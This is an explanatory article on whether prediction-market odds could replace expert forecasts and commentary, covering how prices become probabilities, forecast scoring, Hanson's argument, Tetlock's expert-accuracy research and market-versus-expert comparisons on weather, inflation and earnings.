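# Prediction Markets and the Demand for Expert Opinion

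## The argument that market odds could replace expert opinion

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payoff depends on whether a stated event happens, such as a party winning an election or inflation falling below 3% by December. Researchers at the University of Iowa have run small election markets since 1988, but the large commercial exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, grew only recently. *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* (Futrelle, 2026) cites TRM Labs figures showing that people traded over $20 billion on prediction markets in January 2026, up from about $1.2 billion a month in early 2025.

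The price on a prediction market is a forecast that anyone can look up for free, but most people still get their forecasts from economists, political analysts and columnists. Some of what these sources produce is expert forecasting, in which a specialist states what will happen or how likely it is. Much more of it is commentary, which is published opinion that may contain forecasts but also explanation, advice and argument. Some advocates of prediction markets hold that market prices could replace much of both, and that analysts would then do more useful work.

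### How a bet becomes a probability

Prediction markets trade event contracts, which pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract on an interest-rate cut in March trades at 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance of a cut at 40% values the contract at 40 cents (0.40 × $1), so she expects to gain 10 cents on each and starts buying. Her orders use up the cheapest offers first, so the next contract costs 31 cents, then 32. She stops when the price reaches her own estimate or when she has staked as much as she wants to. Someone who puts the chance at 20% sells, or buys the opposite contract, which pays a dollar if there is no cut. The price settles when nobody wants to trade further, and it moves again when news arrives.

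In the Cato Institute's 2026 podcast interview *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, the economist explains how the contracts are created. Someone splits a sum of cash, say a dollar, into two assets, one that pays if the event happens and one that pays if it does not, and the two then trade separately. Since exactly one of them will pay, their prices have to add up to about a dollar. If they added up to 95 cents, anyone could buy both and keep the difference. A trader who expects good news next week can also buy now and sell after the price rises, without waiting for the outcome.

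When a contract pays $1 if an event happens, people read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance of the event, called the contract's implied probability. Anyone who thinks the figure is wrong can expect to profit by buying or selling, which pushes the price towards what they believe.

The price, however, can differ from the average of traders' beliefs. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, derived the price by assuming that traders care only about their expected winnings and have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs. Such a trader spends her whole budget on "yes" if her belief is above the price and on "no" if it is below. At a "yes" price of 30 cents, a dollar buys 3.33 "yes" contracts or 1.43 "no" contracts. The market needs equal numbers of the two, so 30% of the money must belong to people who believe the chance is above 30%, and 70% to people who believe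 it is below.

That condition allows a wide range of average beliefs, because it fixes how many traders are on each side of the price but not how far their beliefs are from it. The average is lowest, about 9%, when the 70% think the event is impossible and the other 30% think it is barely more likely than the price implies. It is highest, about 51%, when the 70% put the probability just below the price and the 30% are certain the event will happen. In general, for a price *p*, the average belief lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*².

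Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that hardly anyone bets everything on a small disagreement. They gave traders logarithmic utility, under which an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. At price *p*, a trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* then buys *y*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) contracts. With $1,000, the trader who believes 40% buys about 476 contracts at 30 cents, for $143, and keeps the rest. Each trader's purchase is proportional to the gap between belief and price, so the price exactly equals the average belief, weighted by wealth if richer traders think differently from poorer ones.

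With other attitudes to risk, the market price differs from traders' average belief, though usually only slightly. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the gap was typically within one percentage point when beliefs spread over a ten-point range. As a check, they looked at the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents and 62% of people in polls expected him to win. If traders thought roughly as the public did, their average belief was between 54% and 59% under every combination of assumptions they tried.

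Prices match traders' average belief less closely when they are near zero or one dollar, or when opinion is widely scattered. At a price of 3 cents, Manski's much looser range for that average runs from about 0.1% to 5.9%. That is narrow in percentage points, but the top is more than sixty times the bottom. So it is fair to read a 30-cent price as "about 30%", but less reliable to read a 3-cent price as "3%".

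Prices can also be distorted when a market takes a long time to settle. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets*, gives the example of a contract that costs 50 cents and has a 60% chance of paying $1. The buyer expects to make 10 cents whether the market settles tomorrow or in five years, but over five years she could earn more from a bond. She may therefore not buy the contract, even though she knows its price is wrong.

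### Judging a forecast afterwards

One response to Manski was that the relation between the price and the average belief did not matter. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a blog post about an early draft of his paper, described the advocates' claim as the view that the price is a good predictor of the event, perhaps the best one. Testing that claim requires a way to score track records.

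A single outcome shows very little about whether a forecast was good. An event with a 30% chance happens three times in ten, so its happening once does not show that 30% was wrong. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. But a calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

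The Brier score also rewards forecasters for giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts, so lower is better. Suppose a market gives 30% to a rate cut that does not come and 80% to a candidate who wins. The squared gaps are 0.09 and 0.04, so the market scores 0.065. An economist who gave the same events 10% and 60% has squared gaps of 0.01 and 0.16 and scores 0.085. The market did better overall, although the economist was closer on the rate cut. A forecaster who gives every event 50% scores 0.25.

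In the rainy town, the forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21 in the long run. An equally well-calibrated colleague who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest scores 0.09.

Squaring the gap also gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21, but if she says 100% she expects a worse score of 0.30. Wolfers and Zitzewitz took some of their data on beliefs from a football forecasting contest that used this type of scoring rule, and its organisers told contestants that honest forecasting was the best strategy.

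### Where the idea came from

The case usually starts with Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), written against central planning. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only in scattered pieces, many of them local and short-lived, and that prices condense it. If tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and users economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. He allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best available scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose them.

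Later writers cited Hayek's argument about prices as authority for reading market prices as forecasts, but Manski complained that it was broad and vague. Hayek was also writing about the prices of goods, not odds, and he counted it as a merit that a price leaves out the reason it changed. A manufacturer buying tin can do without that reason, but someone reading about a war or an election may need to know why the odds moved.

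Hanson extended the argument from prices in general to bets on disputed questions. He had been working with people who hoped hypertext would improve public debate by making criticism easier to find, but he came to doubt that it would. Around 1988, he recalls in *News Error Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he turned to betting markets as a possibly better way to improve debate. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that academics are rewarded for telling a good story rather than for being right. He proposed markets on scientific controversies and imagined newspapers printing a table of current odds on the science page in place of "balanced" interviews with extremists on all sides.

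Six years later, in a June 1996 web page titled *Idea Futures*, Hanson aimed the same proposal at political pundits and "big-shot academics". He wanted betting markets on most controversial questions and for the public to treat the odds "as our best expert consensus". Real experts would earn money by correcting the odds, while "clueless pundits would learn to stay away".

In 2008, Kenneth Arrow and 21 other scholars, several of them Nobel laureates, published a two-page statement in *Science* asking the US government to lift restrictions on prediction markets. Their evidence supported a more modest role for markets than Hanson wanted. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026), they wrote that market prices could "increase the accuracy" of poll-based election forecasts, companies' own sales forecasts and official weather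 forecasts. In these examples, experts would still make the forecasts, using market prices as one input.

Some advocates still hold a bolder position. One co-author of *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024) had earlier argued that people should stop estimating probabilities themselves and defer to the market wherever it is liquid, meaning that traders can buy and sell a lot without moving the price far. The article compares this to learning how a company such as Nvidia is doing, either by reading its accounts or by looking at its share price.

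In the Cato Institute interview, Hanson gave the economic reason to expect prediction markets to replace expert opinion. He said that journalism, academia and many government agencies all claim to collect, summarise and distribute information, and that prediction markets have the same role. He also called journalism a competitor of prediction markets, and argued that the law should treat leaks to reporters and trades on secrets alike. If these institutions do the same job, the one that does it more accurately and more cheaply ought to win customers from the others. This follows only for customers who come for information, and a newspaper column can serve other purposes too.

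### The argument in six premises

Hanson's 1996 page has most of the argument in one paragraph. Spelled out, it needs six claims.

1. People consume expert opinion largely for its forecasts. If readers mainly want an explanation, or the pleasure of hearing their own side argued well, a better forecast from another source will not draw them away. Hanson himself gives a reason for doubt: in *News Error Markets* he observes that news customers do not seem very interested in accuracy.

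2. Market prices forecast at least as well as the experts do. Hanson rests his case here, on decades of comparisons in which he says markets did about as well as polls and committees, or substantially better. Such a comparison is fair only if both sides answer the same question at the same moment, since whoever speaks later knows more.

3. Prices stay accurate without the experts they displace. Markets depend on informed traders, who trade because research or private knowledge tells them that the price is wrong. Some of that research is the work of the very analysts whose audience the market is supposed to take. The advocates' reply is that trading profits would pay for the research instead.

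4. Markets cover the questions people care about. Sport, politics and cryptocurrency make up 80 to 90% of trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, according to Ryan Bourne, who interviewed Hanson for Cato. Works in Progress argues that liquid markets across a wide range of important topics will not appear unless someone subsidises them.

5. So demand for expert opinion falls. This holds if market prices are a substitute for opinion, a good that lowers demand for another when it becomes cheaper, as e-mail did to letters. If they are a complement, demand rises, as cheap printers raised the demand for ink. A new probability on the screen could well send people looking for someone to explain it.

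6. Effort then moves to better uses. This does not follow from a fall in demand, since a columnist who gives up predicting elections may do nothing more valuable with the time. Hanson offered a mechanism in 1990, in an invented story about a foundation that wants to know the mass of the neutrino. It subsidises a betting market on the answer and leaves the choice of researchers and methods to others. A laboratory spends $300,000 on an experiment, bets on its result while that is still secret, publishes, and makes $400,000 as the odds come round. The money has paid for a finding and not for an opinion.

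These premises can support a weaker or a stronger conclusion. The weaker one is that experts will publish fewer bare predictions. A commentator who would once have written that a bill was likely to pass might now quote the market's 70% and explain why it is not 90%. Walter Frick, a business journalist, took roughly this view in Nieman Lab's *Journalists wake up to the power of prediction markets*, where he recommended that reporters use market odds to complement their other sources. The stronger conclusion is that there will be fewer experts, because fewer people will pay to hear them. Hanson's position falls between the two. He wanted fewer pundits but more reward for people who know something, and he conceded in 1990 that betting markets could not "replace all current institutions".

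The strong conclusion requires the first premise to be true of most readers, while the weak one requires only that some published forecasts are worse than a price the writer could have looked up. The strong conclusion also makes the third premise harder to defend. Traders read what analysts write, so the more analysts the markets displaced, the more the markets would depend on traders doing their own research. A columnist who quotes the price and keeps analysing does not add to this problem.

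## What people want from expert commentary besides a forecast

The argument's first premise is that people consume expert opinion largely for its forecasts. Suppose dockworkers at a large port are threatening to strike, and a prediction market prices a strike before October at 35 cents. A newspaper columnist writing about the dispute may also give a probability, but readers can get at least six other things from the column.

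| What readers get | What it might be in this column | Whether a price can supply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A probability: how likely an event is | A strike is about 35% likely | Yes |
| An explanation: what causes an event or makes it likely | The pension fund is short of money and the union's leader is up for re-election | No. The price moves when the causes change, but traders don't have to give their reasons |
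| A judgement of which questions matter | Drought in the canal will disrupt more trade than a strike | Barely. Trading volume shows what interests traders |
| Advice: what a particular person should do | Importers should order early | In part. Advice needs a probability, but also knowledge of what is at stake |
| A check on officials: evidence of whether they are honest and competent | The minister keeps praising talks that stopped in June | In part. A price can cast doubt on a promise |
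| Entertainment | A comic account of the negotiations | For people who enjoy betting or watching the odds |
| Support for a side | The best case for the dockworkers | No, although partisans like to quote odds that favour them |

Posner (2001), a US judge known for his economic analysis of law, gave a similar but shorter list in *Public Intellectuals*. He argued that academics who write for the general public sell information, entertainment and solidarity. By solidarity he meant the reassurance readers get when an articulate person defends what they already believe. He counted clarifying an issue, or drawing attention to a neglected one, as information.

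Prediction markets do little to direct attention to neglected issues. In his Cato Institute interview, Hanson said that exchanges currently produce information on whatever people want to trade, while journalists write about what people want to read. Neither guarantees that important questions get attention, but a columnist can argue that people are focusing on the wrong question.

The check on officials is harder to classify. In the Overcoming Bias post *Our Authoritarian Default*, Hanson argued that cheap markets on leaders' claims would make them lie and exaggerate less. If a minister promises that the port will reopen by June and the market price implies a 15% chance, reporters can ask her about the difference. But journalists hold officials to account in large part by finding things out. In *Information wants to be unfree*, Pearce points out that ethical reporters can't pay people who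 leak secrets, while a prediction market in effect does, since insiders can bet on what they know. About twelve hours before the Nobel committee announced the 2025 Peace Prize, someone bet on María Corina Machado, and her odds on Polymarket reportedly went from 5% to 70%.

That bet gave the public the name of the likely winner, which was all most people wanted. If a minister had taken a bribe, a rising price on her resignation would be much less useful than a news story, because voters and courts need to know what she did. A reader of Overcoming Bias replied to Hanson that an insider's bet is hard to tell from any other bet until the outcome is known, whereas people can organise against something that a journalist has exposed.

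### If forecasts were free and perfect

Suppose that every listed event has a free and perfectly calibrated probability, and that no expert could give a more informative number. A voter, a shipping firm and a minister are following the port dispute.

The voter can see that a strike is 35% likely and that the government is 60% likely to win the next election. Neither number helps her much in choosing a party, unless she votes tactically. She might pay someone to explain whether the government caused the dispute and whether the opposition's plan for the port would work. But she has little reason to pay much. Posner observes that one person's opinion is unlikely to influence a public question, so it is rational for most people to stay poorly informed. The commentary she does buy will probably include a good deal of entertainment and support for her own side.

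The shipping firm is much closer to the customer in the first premise, because it loses money by acting on a bad forecast. Say it would cost $200,000 to send its ships to another port and $1 million to have them caught in a strike. Diverting is worth it whenever the chance of a strike is above 20%, so at 35% the firm should divert. It no longer needs anyone to forecast the strike, but it does need someone to work out the two costs, which depend on the cargo, the contracts and the space at other ports.

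Planners also need someone to think of dangers that nobody has listed. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), an online debate about expert prediction, the economist John Cochrane advised them to name the events that could hurt them and insure against each according to how likely and how painful it would be. One of his examples was a nuclear reactor that relies on diesel generators to pump its cooling water, where someone has to ask what happens if nobody fills the fuel tank.

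A minister deciding whether to mediate a labor dispute has little use for a market forecast that puts the chance of a strike at 35%, because her own decision affects that chance. Traders may have settled on 35% because they expect her to mediate. If she reads it as a sign that the dispute will resolve itself and stays out, a strike becomes more likely. She needs two probabilities, one for a strike if she mediates and one for a strike if she doesn't.

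Cochrane calls these conditional forecasts and says that most economists spend most of their time on them. A plain forecast can rest on a correlation. For example, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates is a good signal of a coming recession, but a government that forced the gap to change would not prevent the recession by doing so. The minister could get her two numbers from prices only if someone had listed a conditional market, where bets on an outcome count only if another event, such as a policy, happens first. Without one, she would keep paying for advice about cause and effect.

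### How free odds change the value of a newsletter

Most readers of commentary want some mixture of these things, so free odds can make the same publication both less and more useful to them. For example, a hypothetical subscriber might value a trade newsletter at $20 a month, made up of $6 for its forecasts, $9 for its explanations and $5 for everything else, when it costs her $15. If a market then gives her better forecasts for free, they substitute for the newsletter's own, so the newsletter is worth only $14 to her and she cancels.

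But the odds may also make the explanations more useful. If the price of a strike contract jumps from 35 to 60 cents overnight, she can see that something has happened but not what, and she may be keener to read someone who knows. Suppose this raises the value of the explanations from $9 to $12. The newsletter is then worth $17 to her, which is less than before but still more than it costs, so she stays. If the value of the explanations rises to $16, the newsletter is worth $21, more than it was before the market existed. The odds then substitute for the newsletter's forecasts but complement its explanations.

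The newsletter becomes more valuable to a reader if its explanations gain more value than its forecasts lose. For this subscriber, the explanations would have to become at least two-thirds more valuable. Another subscriber might also value the newsletter at $20, but with $15 of that for forecasts and only $3 for explanations. The explanations would then have to become six times as valuable to make up for the lost forecasts, which is hard to imagine. When odds are free, the newsletter should therefore lose the readers who came for forecasts but may keep the rest.

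The explanations could also lose value. Some people read an analyst's reasoning mainly to decide whether to trust the conclusion, and they may skip the reasoning once they have a conclusion they trust from somewhere else. If the value of the explanations to the first subscriber fell to $4, the newsletter would be worth only $9 to her.

Publishers can see who cancels, but not how much the remaining subscribers value the commentary. A reader who once valued a subscription at $20 and now values it at $17 will keep paying if the price is below $17. Steady subscription figures since 2024 would therefore not prove that market odds had no effect on how much readers want commentary.

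### Whether audiences reward accuracy

If readers bought commentary mainly for its forecasts, they would presumably favour commentators who forecast well. The best-known evidence on how well experts forecast is the study behind psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In the study, which Tetlock summarises in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, 284 officials, professors, journalists and other specialists made 28,000 predictions about politics and economics between 1984 and 2003.

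For each question, experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Collins gives the example of GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* counted more than 82,000 predictions, probably by counting each rating separately.

The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance, and they usually lost to simple formulas that extended past trends. According to the Overcoming Bias post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the most elaborate statistical models explained 47% on average. The experts still clearly beat a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates, according to Collins's book review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

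Tetlock reports that the experts with the biggest media profiles tended to forecast worse than their less famous colleagues. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) overstates this by calling fame the one consistent difference between better and worse forecasters. The Overcoming Bias summary describes a mild negative correlation between fame and accuracy, and adds that none of the experts' background characteristics, including fame, had a statistically significant effect. It is safer to conclude that famous experts were no more accurate than obscure ones. This still counts against the first premise, because an audience that came for forecasts, and could tell good ones from bad, should have made the accurate experts famous.

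Experts' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their background did. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt themselves more. Foxes did modestly better than chance and hedgehogs did worse. Hedgehogs were also far more likely to call something certain or impossible, which an editor looking for a strong opinion might prefer.

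Readers may want accuracy and be unable to recognise it. Posner classed opinion as a credence good, one whose quality buyers have to take on trust. A homeowner who pays for a termite treatment, for example, may not learn that it failed until the damage is serious. Buyers of credence goods judge the seller instead, and readers judge commentators by their credentials, style and apparent character. Judging by credentials would not have helped in Tetlock's data, where, according to Overcoming Bias, education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference to accuracy.

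Readers could check forecasts more easily than any other part of commentary, but Posner found that "no one is keeping score". His main example was the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who warned in 1970 that Americans would probably face water rationing by 1974 and food rationing by the end of the decade. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a set of metals would become more expensive over ten years, and he lost more than $500. In October 2000 Ehrlich's newest book ranked 5,899th among more than two million on Amazon. But that book was mostly about evolution, so its buyers may not have wanted forecasts from him.

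Posner also tried to measure whether mistakes reduced the attention commentators received. He compared media mentions of nine public intellectuals who had made serious errors with mentions of a random sample of 28 others. Between 1989 and 1999, mentions of the nine rose by 40% and mentions of the others by 108%, and he concluded that error carried a small penalty. But the gap depends on Robert Bork, the only one of the nine whose mentions fell. He was still in the news in 1989 after the Senate had rejected him for the Supreme Court. Without him, mentions of the remaining eight rose by 110%, about the same as the comparison group.

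The comparison group has a similar problem. Nearly half its mentions in 1999 were of Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who was a senator at the time. The Nation's *Judging the Wise Guys* objected to Posner's method because many people at the top of his list were in the media because they held office. His figures show little about whether audiences punish bad forecasts, but they give no sign of a heavy penalty.

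Posner's explanation for the lack of scorekeeping is more useful than his count. He argues that most readers share the commentator's politics and don't want to embarrass their own side, that predictions are scattered across magazines, speeches and broadcasts where few people would look them up, and, most importantly, that hardly anyone acts on them. He contrasts this with finance, where investors who lost money by following a forecast have often turned on the journalist or analyst who made it. So accuracy seems to matter to audiences when they stand to lose from a mistake, as the shipping firm would. The first premise is probably true of such customers and false of most people who read opinion columns.

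Commentators have little reason to start tracking their own accuracy. In the Cato Unbound debate, Tetlock imagined asking a famous columnist to join a public forecasting contest. A poor result would damage the columnist's reputation, and even a good one would probably fall short of what fans expected. Hanson noted that Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity before they would take part.

### Status or explanation

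Hanson thinks readers would be indifferent to accuracy even if it were easy to measure. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), he argued that forecasting is a minor part of what pundits do for their audiences. People who quote the same few pundits can show each other that they are well read, and they gain status by associating with someone impressive. On this account, hedgehogs do well because audiences can easily understand them and see what they stand for. Hanson added that a well-connected reporter had told him that a large Washington media firm, which he did not name, gave up collecting pundits' track records because readers weren't interested.

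Hanson later extended the idea beyond pundits. His Overcoming Bias post *Against Prestige* attributes the lack of interest in track records, experiments and prediction markets to an ancient habit of deferring to prestigious people, which makes checking up on them feel disloyal. In *Our Authoritarian Default*, he suggested that people accept investigative journalism because it keeps the fight among elites, while a market would let almost anyone challenge the authorities. One reader replied that people ignore prediction markets for the simpler reason that they don't understand them and have never seen anyone use them for anything important.

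A less cynical explanation for deference to reputation is that people want good work but can't judge quality directly, so they use reputation as a rough guide. A reader raised this theory in a comment under *The academic epistemology cross section*, a blog post that makes the status argument about universities, and asked how the two differed. Posner's account of credence goods implies much the same theory. The two explanations predict different responses to a reliable and easily available measure of quality. People who were using reputation as a stand-in should switch to the measure, while people who wanted the association with a reputable source should ignore it.

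Hanson's experience seems to support his theory. When he tried to sell companies internal prediction markets for forecasting things like sales and completion dates, they usually agreed that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but still usually declined. But he also explains that managers in particular might decline because an accurate estimate that a project will miss its deadline can weaken political support for it and leave a record that somebody gave a warning. Newspaper readers have no project to protect, so the companies' refusals are weak evidence about why people read columnists.

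Other writers think that people value expert opinion for the better reason that it contains knowledge a forecasting test does not measure. *The trouble with experts*, a response to Tetlock's book, argues that his method severely underestimates them. According to the paper, experts have useful information and advice on many areas of policy, but politicians seize on their most extreme opinions and overlook what experts agree on. The economist Bryan Caplan defended experts along similar lines on Econlib (2005), and Hanson called this a fine hypothesis and hoped that someone would test it.

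Cochrane argued that experts who barely outforecast chance may still have sound explanations, because some events are unpredictable even to people who understand them well. If anyone knew that share prices would rise tomorrow, traders would buy today, and the rise would happen today instead. He claimed that economists can predict the direction of a tariff's or a minimum wage's effects, but not their size, and that a few simple principles serve them better in such predictions than the fox's many ideas.

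Tetlock thought this was reasonable but doubted it, because he had seen no sign that experts foresaw policy changes any better than other events. He added that conditional forecasts are hard to score because governments rarely enact exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind, so a forecaster who is wrong can say the condition was never met. Hanson replied to Cochrane that one could still score the forecasts whose conditions were met, but that it would take many more forecasts to tell skill from luck. Nobody in the debate had done this on a large scale, so the quality of experts' explanations remained largely unmeasured.

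The first premise requires only that people want explanations, whether or not the explanations are good. If people read commentary for status or for explanation, better market forecasts will not draw many of them away. But these two kinds of reader differ in what could change their minds. Hanson hoped that, because people at least pretend to care about accuracy, a society that made the pretence more visible might shame them into caring. Publishing market odds beside a pundit's prediction could help to do that. Tetlock saw a similar effect on forecasters in a later tournament, where he thought even opinionated hedgehogs became more careful when they expected someone to compare their accuracy with their rivals'. But readers who want to understand a dispute would have no reason to be ashamed, and they would keep paying for explanations however good the odds became, unless they could get equally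 good ones from a chatbot.

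## Market prices and expert forecasts compared on the same questions

Some customers buy forecasts for their accuracy, such as the firm whose ships are due at the striking port. They have reason to switch to market odds only if the argument's second premise holds, that the odds are at least as accurate as the experts they pay now. Researchers have tested this premise by scoring market prices and expert forecasts against the same outcomes for temperatures, inflation, company earnings, flu, elections and interest rates. Markets did well on temperatures and badly on flu, and some of their best-known wins over experts are smaller than they look.

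### Why single misses prove little

Prediction markets had some embarrassing misses in 2026. In CJR's *Are Prediction Markets Actually Good for Journalism?* (2026), Dustin Gouker, who writes a newsletter about the industry, gave two examples. Traders expected Ken Paxton to win the March vote in the Texas Senate primary easily, but John Cornyn came out ahead. Kalshi's prices pointed to a gain of 60,000 US jobs in February, but the country lost 90,000. Fortune (2026) reported on two candidates who lost after Kalshi put their chances at about 75%: the reality-TV personality Spencer Pratt, who did not reach the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral election, and the Kentucky congressman Thomas Massie.

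In a perfectly calibrated market, 75% favourites lose one time in four, so we can't judge a market by the favourites that lost without also counting those that won. Newspapers rarely report the wins. Traders' error of 150,000 on the jobs figure is harder to excuse, but it counts against the second premise only if economists came closer with the same information.

Even a fair comparison needs many questions to show which of two forecasters is better. Suppose that certain events really have a 70% chance, that a market prices them all at 70 cents, and that an expert gives them all 60%. In the long run, the market's Brier score is better by only 0.01 (0.21 against 0.22), and the expert scores better on the 30% of questions where the event doesn't happen. It would take about 340 questions for the market's advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Those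 questions would also have to be independent, unlike thirty daily forecasts of one election, which share a single result.

### Temperatures

Kalshi lists contracts on the next day's highest temperature in several US cities. Each contract covers a range, such as 82–83°F, so the prices together give a probability for every range, which can be used to calculate a probability-weighted average high. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, compared this average with six public forecasts in seven cities. The sample has 7,590 observations, each for one city on one day, between January 2022 and August 2026.

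Crosier measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives big misses more weight. After the first hour of trading, on the morning before the day being forecast, the market's error was 2.44°F. The best public forecast, the National Weather Service's National Blend of Models, had an error of 2.70°F, and the Service's official forecast, which human forecasters edit, had an error of 2.83°F. The market's error was about 10% lower than the National Blend's, and this lead lasted until the following morning.

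Traders can read all these forecasts before they bet, however. The study therefore compares the meteorologists plus the traders with the meteorologists alone, and traders need only correct the errors in the published forecasts. A harder test is whether the market beats the forecast a careful reader could make from the same free sources. Crosier built that benchmark by combining the public forecasts, with weights recalculated every day from earlier days only. The market's lead over this benchmark was smaller, at 3% after the first hour, 4% on the evening before and 3% on the final morning, when it was only weakly significant.

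Anyone could therefore have gained most of the market's 10% lead by combining several forecasts, without betting. The rest of the lead does not seem to come from traders copying the National Blend. The market price hardly moved when a new Blend bulletin came out, while the Blend closed about 15% of its gap to the market by its last bulletin.

One explanation is that traders watch live readings. When Crosier removed the public product that relies most on current observations from the combination, the market's lead on the final morning grew from 3% to 6.4%. Crosier also cites a concurrent study by Patrick Brown, which used a different exchange, 24 locations and 20 forecast products. Brown found the same pattern, with a clear market lead over each product and a much smaller one over a corrected combination.

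Crosier's benchmarks were all free and public. An electricity company that buys a private forecast can't tell from these results whether to cancel it.

### Inflation, unemployment and interest rates

For economic statistics, the natural expert forecast to compare with a market price is the consensus that Bloomberg collects from professional forecasters shortly before each release. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares this consensus with Kalshi's prices on the day of release, using monthly figures since 2022. Because Kalshi's prices give a distribution, the paper uses its mean, median and most likely value as three separate forecasts.

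| Average miss, in percentage points | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi, best to worst of the three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.063 to 0.069 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | 0.070 | 0.070 to 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.107 to 0.117 |

Kalshi was more accurate on headline inflation and about level on the other two statistics. Its lead on headline inflation is less than 0.02 points, and the official figure is published only to the nearest 0.1. The evidence for the lead is also thin. The researchers made eighteen comparisons, covering three Kalshi forecasts, two measures of error and three statistics. Three comparisons significantly favoured Kalshi, all on headline inflation, but two of them were significant only at the lenient 10% level, at which one or two of the eighteen would pass by chance. No comparison went significantly against Kalshi.

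The timing may also have helped the market. Economists submit their forecasts before the release, while traders can read the consensus and keep trading up to release day.

Diercks and his co-authors also compared forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. About 150 days ahead, Kalshi's average error was very similar to that of the professionals in a New York Fed survey. On the day of the decision, the outcome that Kalshi's traders considered most likely was right every time, which was significantly better than the forecast implied by interest-rate futures. But that lead comes from one meeting, in September 2024, when the Fed was expected to cut by either a quarter or half a point and Kalshi's traders leaned towards the half-point cut that it made.

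Kalshi's clearer advantage is that its odds change all day, while the New York Fed runs its survey about every six weeks. The odds also give the probability of every outcome for statistics such as GDP growth and unemployment, something no other traded contracts did.

These odds were roughly calibrated but may overstate the chance of bad economic outcomes, since low inflation and low unemployment happened slightly more often than prices implied. The researchers attribute this to traders paying a little extra for contracts that pay out in bad times, much as people overpay for insurance.

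### Company earnings

In September 2025 Polymarket began listing contracts on whether companies would beat earnings estimates. A contract pays a dollar if the company's earnings per share exceed the average of analysts' forecasts as of the day trading opens. If analysts stopped publishing forecasts, these contracts would have no benchmark.

Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, studied 299 of these contracts from the first two months. They counted a price above 50 cents as a forecast that the company would beat the consensus. One day before the announcement, the market's forecasts were right 77% of the time, compared with 62% for analysts.

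In the same sample, however, 74% of companies beat the consensus, so someone who knew nothing about any company would have been right 74% of the time by always predicting "beat". That is far better than the analysts and three percentage points worse than the market. It is also better than the market's accuracy a week before the announcement, which was 68%.

The market could improve on "always beat" only by identifying companies that would miss. On the day before, it forecast a miss for about 18% of the contracts, or around fifty companies. Roughly thirty of those missed and twenty did not. The market therefore got about ten more contracts right than "always beat" out of nearly 300, a difference that could be luck.

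Counting right and wrong answers understates the market's value in one respect. According to Benzinga's *Anonymous Polymarket Bettors Predict Earnings Better Than Wall Street*, the brokerage Wolfe Research found that companies missed 44% of the time when Polymarket users bet on a miss, against a historical rate of 18%. Those companies still avoided a miss more often than not, so always predicting a beat would have scored better on them. But an investor would want to know that the risk of a miss had more than doubled.

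The analysts' 62% is a doubtful figure, because nobody asked them whether the companies would beat expectations. The researchers took the 171 cases in which analysts had changed their forecasts after trading opened, and counted an upward change as "beat" and a downward change as "miss". But analysts have reasons to publish forecasts below what they expect, since managers like to announce that they beat expectations and analysts want to stay on good terms with managers. The share of companies that beat the consensus rose from about 45% in 1983 to roughly 75% in 2025. An analyst who lowers a forecast by a cent may therefore still be confident that the company will beat it.

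Gómez-Cram and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by turning each contract price into a forecast of earnings per share. They started from the analysts' consensus and moved it up or down until the chance of earnings exceeding the original consensus matched the contract price. This method assumes that earnings surprises have the same distribution for every company. The resulting forecasts were almost as accurate as the analysts' own, or slightly more so, with typical errors of 1.29% and 1.30% of the share price.

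The market corrected the analysts' tendency to forecast too low. Companies beat the analysts' forecasts 75% of the time and the market's 46% of the time. A reader who knows about this tendency can make much of the correction without a market.

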